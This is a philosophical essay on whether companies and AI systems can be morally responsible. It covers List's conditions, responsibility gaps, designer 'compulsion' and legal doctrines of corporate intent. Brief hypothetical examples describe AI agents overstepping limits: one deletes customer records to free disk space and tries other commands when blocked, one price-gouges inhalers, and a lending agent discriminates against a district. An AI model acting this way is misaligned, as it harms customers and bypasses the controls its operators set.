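People often do harm without being to blame, because someone pushed, forced or deceived them. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that current theories do not allow for companies to have such excuses, or for us to blame a company by mistake. Suppose a foreign official planted a mole in BP who caused an oil spill, and BP's policies had nothing to do with it. BP would not be to blame. But if we had blamed BP only because no individual seemed responsible, finding the mole would clear the company while telling us almost nothing new about it, so it is unclear what we had got wrong about BP.

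This is a fair objection to anyone who infers that a company is responsible from the fact that nobody else is. List rejects that inference too, and his conditions allow excuses, since a company can lack information or control. The mole case also has a simpler explanation, which is that we were wrong about what caused the spill. We had assumed it came from how BP weighs safety against cost, but it came from a plan BP knew nothing about.

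Bhargava and Velasquez accept that a group might have an excuse if someone took one of its members hostage and the others voted to do something wrong to save her. But in that case the members' own attitudes explain the decision. Bhargava and Velasquez ask for a case in which the group has an excuse and its members' attitudes don't fully capture the group's attitudes, and they say they can't easily think of one.

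The voting procedures behind the discursive dilemma can commit a firm to something that none of its directors favours. Suppose a firm decides in this way to empty a tank into a river. All the directors believe the water in the tank is clean, because a laboratory has sent them convincing forged results. The water kills the fish. The firm has a good excuse, because it had good reason to think the water was clean. The excuse is for a decision that no director personally favoured.

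Bhargava and Velasquez argue that when a company's members are responsible for what it does, the company itself nearly always has an excuse, because it can do only what its members make it do. They compare the company to a woman who can't avoid committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered her brain. But the neuroscientist is an outsider, while the directors are part of the company, and we don't excuse a burglar because his own neurons caused his actions. The comparison works better when outsiders take over a company's procedures, for example by bribing most of its board.

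### How can a pattern cause anything?

Functionalists can at least ask whether the Don's intention, which they take to be a state inside him, led to the shot. Interpretivists have no such state to look for, and they can't settle the matter by successful prediction alone. Someone outside the factory who ascribed to the company an intention to release its waste would see the technician's accident as confirming their prediction.

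There is also a problem in principle with saying that a company's intention caused its act. If the intention is a pattern in the company's behaviour, the act seems to be part of that pattern, and we wouldn't say that a wet week caused the rain that fell on its Tuesday. Interpretivists can reply that the pattern includes what the company would do in circumstances that never arise, so the company can have the intention before it acts on it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But when the glass breaks, the impact and the weak bonds between its molecules seem to be the full cause, which leaves no causal role for its fragility.

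An observer can make the explanation less circular by leaving the disputed act out of her evidence. She first ascribes the intention based on the company's other conduct, then asks whether it explains the act. If she counts the act itself as evidence of the intention, "it did this because it wanted to" explains no more than saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to. Leaving the act out still doesn't tell her how a pattern can affect what happens.

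### Boiling water and tired drivers

Jackson and Pettit's theory of program explanation offers one way to explain how a harm can be an entity's own act. Szigeti's *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control* illustrates the theory with a closed glass container that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule, or a small cluster of them, cracks the wall by hitting it, but the boiling ensures that another would have done so if this one hadn't. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the crack. It is causally relevant, although only the molecule is causally efficacious.

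Program explanation suits interpretivism because it lets a company's attitude help explain an event without being a further force acting on it. Suppose a freight company aims to deliver every parcel within a day, however little its drivers sleep. One driver falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist. If he had refused the trip, the dispatcher would have given it to another driver who was just as tired. The company's aim "programs for" an exhausted driver being on the road, in the sense that it makes it likely there will be one, and this driver's choices explain why it was him.

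The theory can be applied to software in the same way. For example, an AI agent with the goal of freeing up space on a company's disk might delete a folder of customer records. One command would delete them, but if the system blocked it, the agent would try another. The agent's goal explains why the records are likely to be deleted, whichever command it uses.

The Don's case is a problem for this theory. If the toddler hadn't fired, the Don would have killed Sollozo a little later, because he intended to. So the intention seems to ensure Sollozo's death, just as the boiling ensures the crack. If ensuring an outcome were enough for responsibility, the Don would be responsible for the toddler's shot, and the company with the badly placed lever would be guilty of deliberately releasing its waste.

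A defender of Jackson and Pettit's theory can point out that the boiling explains the speed of both the molecule that actually broke the glass and those that might have, whereas the Don's intention explains only the shot he would have fired. The theory gives the right result if we require an attitude to help explain the event that actually led to the harm. The freight company's aim passes this test, because the dispatcher was following the company's schedule when he sent that driver out.

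But anyone who accepts this requirement accepts much of Szigeti's objection. He argues that non-causal control can't be a basis for responsibility because it gives the wrong kind of information about how an outcome came about. Even if another tired driver would have made the trip, the cyclist's family wants to know how this collision happened. Szigeti concludes that a group must have causal control over what it is responsible for. He thinks this is a problem for philosophers such as Pettit, who want to hold the company responsible without making the driver any less responsible.

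### When the goal makes the difference

List's account of causal control comes closer to what Szigeti asks for. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he treats it as one of three conditions for free will:

- *Intentional agency.* The entity can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has different courses of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

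List thinks that these conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, are jointly necessary and sufficient for free will, and that AI systems could meet them. Moral responsibility requires free will in this sense, but it also requires moral agency.

List argues that a deterministic program can meet the second condition, even though the exact state of the computer fixes what it does next, because its options are open at the level at which we describe it as an agent. For example, "it wants a cheap supplier and knows of two" is true of many exact states of the computer, some of which lead to one supplier and some to the other. A critic may say that this openness is only a gap in the description, because the computer was in just one of those states. List answers that choosing is something agents do, so the agent's level is the right one for asking whether there was a choice.

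He doesn't want to ascribe free will to every chess program. We can also describe a simple program as a rule that assigns a single move to each position, and he says we should ascribe free will only when treating the system as a choosing agent explains it better than the rule does. He notes the possible objection that the rule may have to mention the program's goals, in which case it still relies on them.

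For causal control, List uses the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" is a difference-making cause of this action because two claims are true:

1. If he didn't have the intention, he wouldn't raise his arm.
2. If he had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm.

The exact state of his brain fails the first test. If one neuron had fired slightly later, that state would have been different, but his arm would still have gone up. So the intention may explain the action better than the brain state that realises it.

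Suppose a property company wants to sell a building with no tenants in it, and has the caretaker turn off the heating to drive out the last few. If the company hadn't wanted them gone, it would have left the heating on. If it had wanted to empty a different building with a different caretaker, it would have found someone to turn off the heating there too. The company's goal therefore made the difference to whether the tenants lost their heating. The caretaker's choice to obey may also have made a difference, so blaming the company needn't excuse him.

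For example, a program that sets prices for a pharmacy chain might double the price of inhalers during a wildfire. Engineers can rerun that day with less weight on revenue and see whether the price stays down. They can then restore the original weight, change the town and the product, and see whether the price goes up again. If both happen, the goal of raising revenue explains the increase better than any single step in the calculation does.

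By this test, the shooting is not the Don's own act, because the toddler would still have fired if the Don had felt no ill will towards Sollozo. Nor is the harm the company's act in the case of the technician who leaned on the lever, or BP's in the story about the mole. The test also works, at least roughly, when a wish causes harm in the wrong way. If the Don's hatred made his arm shake and the shaking pulled the trigger in the toddler's hand, the shot would depend on the hatred. But it wouldn't have happened if he had been sitting down or holding the child on his other arm, so the second claim would be false. How clear this result is depends on which circumstances we count as similar.

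The test can go wrong when someone else is ready to cause the same harm. Suppose the Don shoots Sollozo himself, while a henchman waits to shoot if the Don loses his nerve. Sollozo would have died even without the Don's intention, but the Don is obviously a murderer. List's test gives the right answer only if we apply it to the Don's firing, and not to Sollozo's death. The Don wouldn't have fired without the intention, and his bullet then killed Sollozo. It is harder to separate a company's action from the harm that follows, because we may be unsure which of its members' movements are the company's own actions.

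It can be hard to tell whether a harm is a company's own act when an employee breaks the rules for the company's sake. *A Pathology of Group Agency* (Rachar 2024) discusses whether a group may be responsible when members act on what they take its interests and attitudes to be, but against its explicitly stated view. Suppose a salesman pays a bribe that company policy forbids. If the company has promoted everyone who won contracts this way and never asked how they did it, an interpreter has good reason to ascribe to it the goal of winning contracts by any means, and the bribe probably depends on that goal. If the company has dismissed people for bribery and the salesman hid the payment from his managers, the bribe is much more likely to have been his own idea.

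### Forty rejected applications

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent decide on mortgage applications, and the agent meets the other conditions for being open to blame. For a year it has asked applicants from one poor district for more documents than anyone else and offered them worse terms, even when their incomes were the same. The staff ascribe to it the goal of lending as little as possible in that district. One Monday it rejects all forty applications from there, and several families lose homes they had agreed to buy.

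The rejections fit the goal perfectly. But that morning a credit agency had sent the bank a faulty file that gave everyone in the district a credit score of zero. The agent might have rejected the applications because of where the applicants lived, or because it relied on the false scores. Investigators could look for evidence of which reason it acted on.

| What they check | Evidence that the goal produced the rejections | Evidence for an excuse |
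|---|---|---|
| They correct the scores and run Monday again | It still rejects most of the forty | It approves the applicants it would approve elsewhere |
| They keep the zeros but hide where the applicants live | It asks the agency for new scores | It still rejects all forty |
| They give a rich district the same zeros | It questions them there | It rejects the rich applicants too |
| They read the record of its steps | It noticed the error and used the scores anyway | It had no sign of the error and no way to check |
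| They look at who had access to it | Nobody interfered | An employee had ordered it to reject the district |

These results may conflict. Suppose the agent rejects the forty applicants when the scores are correct, and also when it can't see where they live. Then the goal and the faulty file were each enough to produce the rejections. The investigators need to find out which one caused the rejections on Monday, for example by checking whether the agent had ruled out the district before it opened the file. They can learn this only from what happened inside the agent. An interpretivist who refused to look there would have to leave the question open.

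If the file caused the rejections, the agent is excused only if it couldn't reasonably have known better. Forty scores of zero in one morning should have looked suspicious, and if the agent could have asked for new ones, it may be to blame for not asking. That would be carelessness, which is different from shutting out the district on purpose. If a company had made the decisions instead, investigators couldn't rerun Monday's decisions. They would have to compare how it treated similar applicants at other times and read what its staff wrote before anyone complained.

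The agent might also have an excuse if someone else gave it the goal. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a lending program written by a racist programmer who later gives up his racist beliefs, while the program keeps rejecting the same people. As *Group Responsibility and Historicism* explains, *structuralists* hold that an agent's responsibility for an act depends only on its psychology when it acts, while *historicists* hold that it also depends on the agent's past. Both sides agree that the past can matter indirectly, as when someone who freely got drunk is to blame for what he does while drunk. For a structuralist, it makes no difference that the programmer planted the goal. A historicist may excuse the program, especially if it never had a chance to question the goal. But the goal would still have produced the rejections, so this excuse would be very different from the one the faulty file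 provides.

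## Does the case for corporate responsibility carry over to AI systems?

Whether a bank or an AI agent rejected forty applicants, investigators would ask what it was aiming at, what it knew and what it could have done instead. List thinks the same questions apply because companies and AI systems are two versions of the same thing. If he is right, anyone who accepts that some companies can be responsible has no principled reason to rule out responsibility for every possible machine.

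### An artificial intelligence that runs on people

An engineer could write the three directors' premise-based procedure as a few lines of code, and a computer would reach the same conclusion about the filter from the same votes. The logician Rohit Parikh calls such procedures and institutions "social software". List extends the idea to whole agents, so a firm, on this view, is an AI system made up of people. He distinguishes three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in firms and states.

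One can put the resulting argument in four steps:

1. Some well-organised companies are fit to be held responsible.
2. They are fit because they can make moral judgements and act on them, get the information they need, and control what they do. It doesn't matter which hardware gives them these capacities.
3. Engineers could in principle give an AI system the same capacities.
4. So an AI system could in principle be fit to be held responsible.

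List claims much less about existing AI systems. He wrote in 2021 that the first generation did not come close to qualifying, and that he wasn't claiming any truly conversable AI system existed. Whether a given system qualifies is an empirical question, as it is for a company. Chatbots have since become far better at discussing reasons, but it is still hard to tell whether an argument has changed anything beyond the conversation.

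He also credits earlier writers. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed legal personhood for AI in 1992, with corporations as a precedent. Migle Laukyte developed the philosophical parallel at greater length in 2014 and 2017. She applied versions of List and Pettit's conditions to AI systems and concluded that such systems could be responsible. List and Pettit treat groups as persons partly because of what groups can do, rather than what they are made of, and Laukyte argued that this reason largely carries over to machines.

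Step 2 is the most controversial. Someone can accept that companies are responsible and still insist that the hardware matters, because a company's hardware is people, who are already responsible agents.

### The ferry that nobody sank

Much of the intuitive support for corporate responsibility comes from disasters. In 1987 a passenger ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost two hundred people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The bridge had no light to warn the captain that they were open, and managers on shore had dismissed requests for one. List, who takes the case from Pettit, quotes the verdict that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness". But the legal proceedings that followed held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate.

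Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a definition of the problem. In the version that List adapts, there is a responsibility gap when three things are true:

- A "merely minimal agent", which can act but does not count as a bearer of responsibility, does something.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- If an ordinary human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

If one man had owned and run the ferry alone, and had been as careless as the company was, people would have blamed him for the deaths. If the company is only a minimal agent, and the faults of its staff don't amount to what his would have been, there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich admits that animals can leave such gaps too. A dog may bite a postman even though its owner took every precaution, and few people think this calls for a new theory of responsibility.

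Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would create responsibility gaps. Their makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do, so society must either stop using them, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Keles (2025) describes how each party may then point to another. Users can say they didn't fully understand the algorithm, designers can say they assumed people would use it responsibly, and nobody can blame the AI system because it isn't conscious. But List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will attack, but he is to blame when it attacks someone. Gaps still seem possible, because a system could do harm even if its developers, owners, operators and regulators had all taken proper care.

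It doesn't follow that the system itself is responsible, any more than a hurricane is. By definition, there is a gap only if whatever acted is a merely minimal agent. If the ferry company was fit to be held responsible, there was no real gap, and people just failed to blame the right party. If it wasn't, the gap was real, but blaming the company would have been a mistake. The disaster shows that one of these is true, but to find out which, we have to look at what the company was capable of.

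Bhargava and Velasquez deny that there is any shortfall of responsibility to fill. They accuse Pettit and List of assuming that every bad event comes with a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear, when sometimes nobody is responsible. They are right to reject the idea of a fixed amount, but Himmelreich's definition doesn't rely on it. His definition compares what happened with a case in which one person did the same thing. When a company's carelessness kills people, their families can reasonably ask why they should be able to demand less from it than they could from a person who had done the same.

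Pettit also worries that if companies can't be responsible, people who want to do harm will set up companies to do it for them. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that these people would be responsible for creating an organisation with a bad purpose and for trying to hide behind it. List similarly worries that people will escape blame for harm involving AI by saying that "the algorithm did it". Bhargava and Velasquez's answer works for deliberate schemes, whether they use a company or an AI system. It doesn't help much with the ferry company, which wasn't set up to do harm, or with a hospital that lets a program make more and more of its decisions because the staff are busy.

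### Which of them do the members help?

A company consists of people and acts through them, while an AI system typically does neither. Philosophers on all sides accept this but draw opposite conclusions from it. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2016) deny that either companies or robots can be responsible. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, the computer scientist Simon Courtenage (2023) argues that companies can be responsible but machines, at least as currently designed, cannot.

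| | Can a company be responsible? | Can an AI system be responsible? | What difference do a company's members make? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Yes, if it is well organised | In principle | They are one way of implementing an agent |
| Courtenage | Yes | No, unless its design leaves it very free | They bring free will that the company's design doesn't control |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | No | Probably not | They control the company, so the responsibility is theirs |
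| Bhargava and Velasquez | Hardly ever | An open question | They leave the company no choice, which excuses it |

List says the difference is that people constitute a company, but usually only cause an AI system to exist and to be as it is. A company's attitudes *supervene* on its members' attitudes, which means that, with the rules held fixed, the company's attitudes can't change unless some member's do. The company's attitudes are still distinct from its members', since in the filter case the firm holds a view that most of its directors reject. An AI system is more independent than a company in this respect, because its goals would stay the same even if all its engineers changed their minds or died.

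List compares designers to parents, who do a lot to shape their child but aren't normally responsible for what she does as an adult. People can still share responsibility for what a company or an AI system does if they carry out its decisions, authorise them, or design the structure behind them. In the ferry company, these people would include the ship's officers, the board and whoever wrote the safety procedures, and for an AI system, its operator, owner and developers. But their shares may add up to less responsibility than one human being would have borne for the same act.

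Bhargava and Velasquez draw the same contrast with the lending program that stayed racist after its programmer had reformed. They say a group would behave differently, because members who gave up their racist beliefs would also begin to remove its racist policies. This seems hasty. A bank's scoring formula might keep penalising applicants from one district for years after the people who wanted the penalty had left, because nobody remembers what that part of the formula is for. Still, the bank's own staff can remove the penalty once they find it, whereas the program has nobody inside it who might notice the problem.

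Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the members' control over a group makes it unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right. They accept that a group's view can differ from its members' views, but the members deliberately set up the procedures that produce such differences. The group's purpose is also the members' own, and the group acts only when the members knowingly do their parts.

This is convincing for the three directors, at least if they founded the firm and wrote its rules. It is less convincing for a clerk who joins a bank with forty thousand employees and a charter written in 1850. She controls her own actions, but she didn't choose the bank's purpose, and no single employee controls how everyone's work fits together. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that the employees control this jointly, but forty thousand people acting jointly under the bank's rules are hard to distinguish from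 the bank.

Hakli and Mäkelä admit that this argument doesn't apply to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control. Bhargava and Velasquez likewise think that machines lack the excuse they give to companies, because nobody inside a machine forces it to act. They conclude that anyone who wants to show that an AI system is responsible would do better to argue for this directly than to begin with companies.

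They don't say that the direct argument would succeed, and they raise a problem for it. If a driverless car kills someone, it is unclear what holding the car responsible would involve. They say that infecting its software with a virus would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. When a court fines a company, the shareholders usually bear the loss, and Pettit hopes that this will make them watch the board more closely. A car has no shareholders to respond in this way. But punishing a company also hurts innocent people who work there, such as its cleaners, and a car has no such members to hurt.

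We blame people partly to punish them, but also to show them what they did wrong, in the hope that they will see it and act differently. A machine that could respond to reasons could in principle respond to blame in this second way without suffering.

### Borrowed conversability

When a company responds to a good objection, it is usually because somebody who works there has read it, seen the point and persuaded a colleague. List replies that any mechanism will do. That may be a good defence of corporate responsibility, but it doesn't show that the case carries over to AI systems. A company made up of people who understand moral arguments is little evidence that engineers could build something that understands them out of parts that don't.

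A better reply uses the human brain as an example. A person can follow an argument even though no single neuron can, so an entity can be conversable without having conversable parts. But the evidence now comes from human beings instead of companies, roughly as Bhargava and Velasquez recommended.

Besides their skill at reasoning, a company's members may also contribute moral self-awareness. As Courtenage reports, the philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that responsibility requires this, and she defines it as a conscious attitude towards the thought "I will do wrong". A company can have such an attitude through its members, but a machine has no members to supply it. Courtenage objects that children and people with dementia are conscious without being responsible, and that customers blame companies while knowing that companies themselves aren't conscious. The first point shows only that consciousness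 isn't sufficient for responsibility, so it could still be necessary. The second is consistent with Collins's view, because the companies that customers blame have conscious members.

Suppose a drug company replaced the members of its safety committee, one each year, with AI agents that read the same reports and voted under the same rules. If the committee still responded to evidence and complaints exactly as before, List would have no reason to call it less conversable. Collins would presumably say that something was lost when the last person left, and that the company would stop being responsible if it employed nobody who could be troubled by harming a patient. Which answer seems right depends on whether the human members mattered because they were conscious or because they did a job that something else could do.

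Philosophers have begun to study such mixtures. At *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop the Institute for Ethics in AI held in Oxford in July 2025, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a group of people and AI systems can be blameworthy. Christian Neuhäuser had suggested ten years earlier that people and machines could together form a responsible agent, and that the machines would bear some of the responsibility for their part. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that hybrid groups can't be responsible agents, and that a robot that isn't a moral agent can't be even partially responsible. On this view, the drug company's machines couldn't share the blame for a bad decision, though the people they replaced could have.

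### Ann, Beth and the robot's reward

Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that robots will one day be conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on their own values. They argue that the way robots came to have these capacities may still rule out responsibility. This approach avoids the stalemate in which arguments against responsible robots often end, where a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack and engineers promise to build it into future robots.

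Their argument depends on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that autonomy depends partly on an agent's past. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about many other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working all day and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

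For Mele, a value isn't authentically someone's own if it is *compelled*. Roughly, this means that it came about without her control, that she can't get rid of it, and that she didn't arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä apply the idea to robots as follows:

1. A robot needs some objective, such as a reward to maximise. Without one it would do nothing, and it wouldn't even learn.
2. From the intentional stance, this objective is something that the robot wants.
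3. The robot didn't choose the objective and can't get rid of it.
4. So the objective is compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of it.

It doesn't help if the robot learns things that surprise its designers, since the objective guides what it learns.

An interpretivist can question step 2, because the goals that best predict what a system does may differ from the reward that engineers chose. Engineers may train a language model by rewarding answers that people like, but the deployed model receives no reward and may have acquired goals that nobody intended. If so, its designers are unlike the brainwashers, who gave Beth exactly the values that the dean had ordered. This doesn't refute the argument, because Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion doesn't have to be intended.

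That concession creates a bigger problem for them, because people are also products of their genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of external causes destroy autonomy. But evolution has given most of us a love of our children and a fear of pain, which we never chose and could hardly get rid of. A father who lies to the police to protect his son acts out of such a love, and we still hold him responsible for the lie. If unchosen and permanent desires removed responsibility, few people would be responsible for much of what they do.

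Hakli and Mäkelä's own example of human freedom suggests that a better test is whether an agent can reconsider the particular values that led it to do harm. The son of a tyrannical soldier grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he begins to feel uncomfortable, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. He may never have chosen the feeling that started this change, but he could reconsider the particular values that had led him to kill and give them up when he found good reasons to. An AI system might be able to do the same with its harmful goals even if some very general objective stayed fixed. Hakli and Mäkelä present their argument as a way to explain why people doubt that robots are moral agents, and they don't claim to have settled the question.

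### Can a machine escape its design?

Courtenage also compares designers to manipulators, but thinks the comparison excuses machines and not companies. He distinguishes between limiting someone's options and controlling how she chooses. Suppose Xavier wants Zoe to suffer and blocks all of Yvonne's options except those that would hurt Zoe. If Yvonne decides to empty Zoe's bank account, she may still be to blame, because this may be what she really wanted to do. But if Xavier secretly alters Yvonne's mind so that she can't even conceive of leaving Zoe alone, Yvonne isn't to blame. Courtenage thinks designers control a machine's choices in a similar way, because they need to be sure that it will pursue their goal.

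Companies have designs too, in the form of charters, policies and goals that their founders chose. But Courtenage argues that a company can still be responsible, because its design doesn't control its members' wills. If the directors come to care about pollution, for example, they can rewrite the company's policies. He holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that a company's members prevent it from being total. Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion, that a company can't be responsible because its members control it.

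Courtenage argues that a machine could not free itself by rewriting its own code, because it would judge its design by standards that came from that design. If it changed the standards first, it would have to use the old ones to choose the new ones.

Toni Erskine, a political theorist who also spoke at the Oxford workshop, thinks a responsible machine would need the ability to revise its own code. She distinguishes between "flesh-and-blood" moral agents, "institutional" ones such as most states and companies, and "synthetic" ones, which would be machines. To be moral agents, institutions need, among other things, a way of reaching decisions that can differ from their members' views, a way of carrying out those decisions, and an identity that lasts over time. She thinks no existing machine is a moral agent. A naval missile system that finds and fires at its own targets is autonomous only in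 a weak sense. A synthetic moral agent would have *reflexive* autonomy, meaning it could evaluate the code that guides it, change that code, and act for reasons of its own.

If Courtenage's argument about rewriting code were sound, no machine could meet Erskine's condition in a way that mattered, but neither could any person. The mercenary judged his old values by other values and feelings that he already had, and these came from somewhere too. Nobody can judge their own mind without relying on some part of it. Erskine's condition is therefore reasonable as long as she doesn't require a machine to choose its values without already having any.

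Courtenage concedes that a robot whose design controls very little might be free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak the design would have to be. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how to do this from the happy people it meets. Language agents are similar in that their training leaves most of their goals open. But users then supply those goals, and an agent may drop one goal for another just because it is prompted to. This makes it more like Beth than the mercenary, because Beth's values also changed when somebody else wanted them to.

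### A licence for high-stakes systems

List thinks regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if structures are in place to ensure that those organisations are fit to be held responsible. The same rule would apply to autonomous AI systems, except that a system that isn't fit to be held responsible could still get a licence if its legal representatives took on full responsibility for what it does. In either case, regulators could require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation.

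Without the alternative, an engineer could qualify only by building a moral agent. List describes two ways to do this. Engineers can write moral rules into the system, which makes it easier to check in advance that it will comply. But nobody can foresee every situation a driverless car might face, such as a choice between hitting a child and swerving into the mirror of a parked car. Engineers can instead train the car on thousands of traffic situations labelled with the right response. This may come closer to human judgement, but it is harder to verify.

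Philosophers also disagree about how much the car would have to achieve. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) starts from how people hold one another responsible in practice, and argues that robots that reliably follow moral rules could show enough moral agency in their behaviour to belong to the moral community. List requires the car to be able to judge what is right and act on that judgement. A car that had merely learned to produce the labelled responses might meet Gogoshin's standard but not List's. List also endorses an "ethical black box", proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which would record a system's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct what happened before an accident, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder.

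It would be risky for regulators to set the standard too low. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) reported that American states were drafting laws to prohibit AI personhood, which some opponents argue would spread responsibility away from humans. Erskine warns of "misplaced responsibility", which happens when people treat machines as moral agents when they aren't. One of her examples is a many-legged robot built to clear landmines by stepping on them. During a test it lost one leg after another and kept crawling on the last one, until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. If an officer can see suffering in a machine that feels nothing, other people may as easily mistake a machine for a responsible decision-maker and feel less responsible themselves.

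Most companies would probably choose the alternative. Proving that a car is a moral agent would be slow and perhaps impossible, but a manufacturer can easily appoint a representative and buy insurance. So the proposal could work even if the parallel with companies fails and no machine ever qualifies in its own right. Where a system isn't a moral agent, List also suggests strict liability, under which its owners or operators would have to pay for any harm it did even if they weren't at fault. This would encourage them to make it as safe as possible.

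A company can transfer liability much more easily than accountability. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an officer orders the use of an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame him for everything it does, since he can't control it. But blaming nobody is unfair to the people it kills. A self-driving car's legal representative would be in much the same position as the officer. She could pay the victims of a crash that she could not have foreseen or prevented, but she would have done nothing wrong unless she should have kept the car off the road.

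## What do courts use ascribed intent for?

Courts can make someone pay without finding that anyone intended anything, as they would with the legal representative of a self-driving car. They can also find that one party acted intentionally and make another pay. If a nightclub's doorman punches a customer on purpose, the club may have to pay because he did it in the course of his work.

In *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations*, the Australian judge James Edelman (2023) describes two ways a company can be held responsible for what its employees do. A court may attribute an employee's *liability* to the company, which is then liable for a wrong that someone else committed. Or it may attribute the employee's *act* to the company, along with any mental state behind it, whether or not the employee is liable too. The company then counts as having done the act itself, and as having known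 or intended what the employee knew or intended.

### A joke, some scrap metal and a chair

Courts count different things as intent depending on what they need it for. In contract law, they use it to separate binding promises from casual talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man had written out an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to take him seriously. An idealised interpreter with access to all of Zehmer's behaviour might have concluded that he was joking. The court deliberately used less evidence, because a buyer can rely only on what he can see.

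In criminal law, intent helps to grade fault. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, lists four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a man burns down a warehouse and kills the watchman. He may have wanted the watchman dead, or wanted only the insurance money but known that the watchman was inside. He may have realised that somebody might be there and gone ahead anyway, or failed to consider the risk when he should have. His degree of blame differs across the four cases, even though the watchman dies in each.

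Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, uses a broader idea of intent. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The court held that he could have intended the contact without wishing to harm her, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

Gervais and Nay conclude from cases like these that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and doesn't describe a property of minds. This fits the farm well, but it doesn't fit *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which they also cite. Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury hadn't been free to decide whether he really thought so. Jurors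 do have to infer intent from circumstances, as Gervais and Nay stress, but the circumstances are only evidence of what the defendant believed. If Morissette honestly believed that nobody owned the casings, he wasn't guilty of theft, even if convicting him would have been useful.

### The gym that loses letters

A company's state of mind is harder to establish, because courts have to decide where to look for it. Suppose a chain of gyms lets people join online in two minutes but cancel only by post. The letters go to an office that often loses them, and the company keeps charging people who have left. A court would have to decide whether the company knows it is doing this.

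English judges traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind and will", meaning the few people who control it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then run out of the reduced packets. The manager should have noticed, but the House of Lords held that he was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's, so Tesco escaped conviction. The same rule helped defeat the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, because prosecutors couldn't show that anyone senior enough was guilty of manslaughter. Under this rule, the gym company knows about the charges only if a director or somebody of similar rank does.

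The rule works well for a company that one person runs, but it makes large companies harder to convict than small ones. It also gives directors a reason not to read complaints. It resembles the philosophical view that an observer who predicts Ford is really interpreting Ford's executives. A court that follows the rule never has to interpret the company itself.

American federal courts have long applied a broader rule. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), they have been able to attribute to a company the crimes that an ordinary employee commits in the course of the job. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court also allowed the knowledge of several employees to be combined and attributed to the company. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. Banks had to report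 cash withdrawals of that size, and this bank didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance because no single employee knew everything. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, which it could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

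Under the collective-knowledge rule, the gym company would know about the charges if the post room knows that letters go missing, the call centre knows which customers say they have cancelled, and the billing team knows whom it is still charging. But adding facts together can produce beliefs that don't explain what an organisation does. Suppose a hospital's pharmacist learns that a manufacturer has recalled a batch of pills, while a nurse on another ward has recorded that a patient took pills from that batch. By addition, the hospital knows that the patient has taken recalled pills. We would then predict that the hospital will warn the patient, but it doesn't, because nobody has put the two facts together. The 9/11 commission made much the same complaint about the FBI. The rule is easier to defend as one about what an organisation ought to have worked out, but then it punishes something closer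 to negligence than to knowledge.

### Pancakes

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the legal scholar Elise Bant (2025) develops an alternative she calls *systems intentionality*. Companies have no natural minds, so they engage with the world through systems of conduct, policies and practices. On her model, a court can identify a company's state of mind from these systems without first finding a guilty individual.

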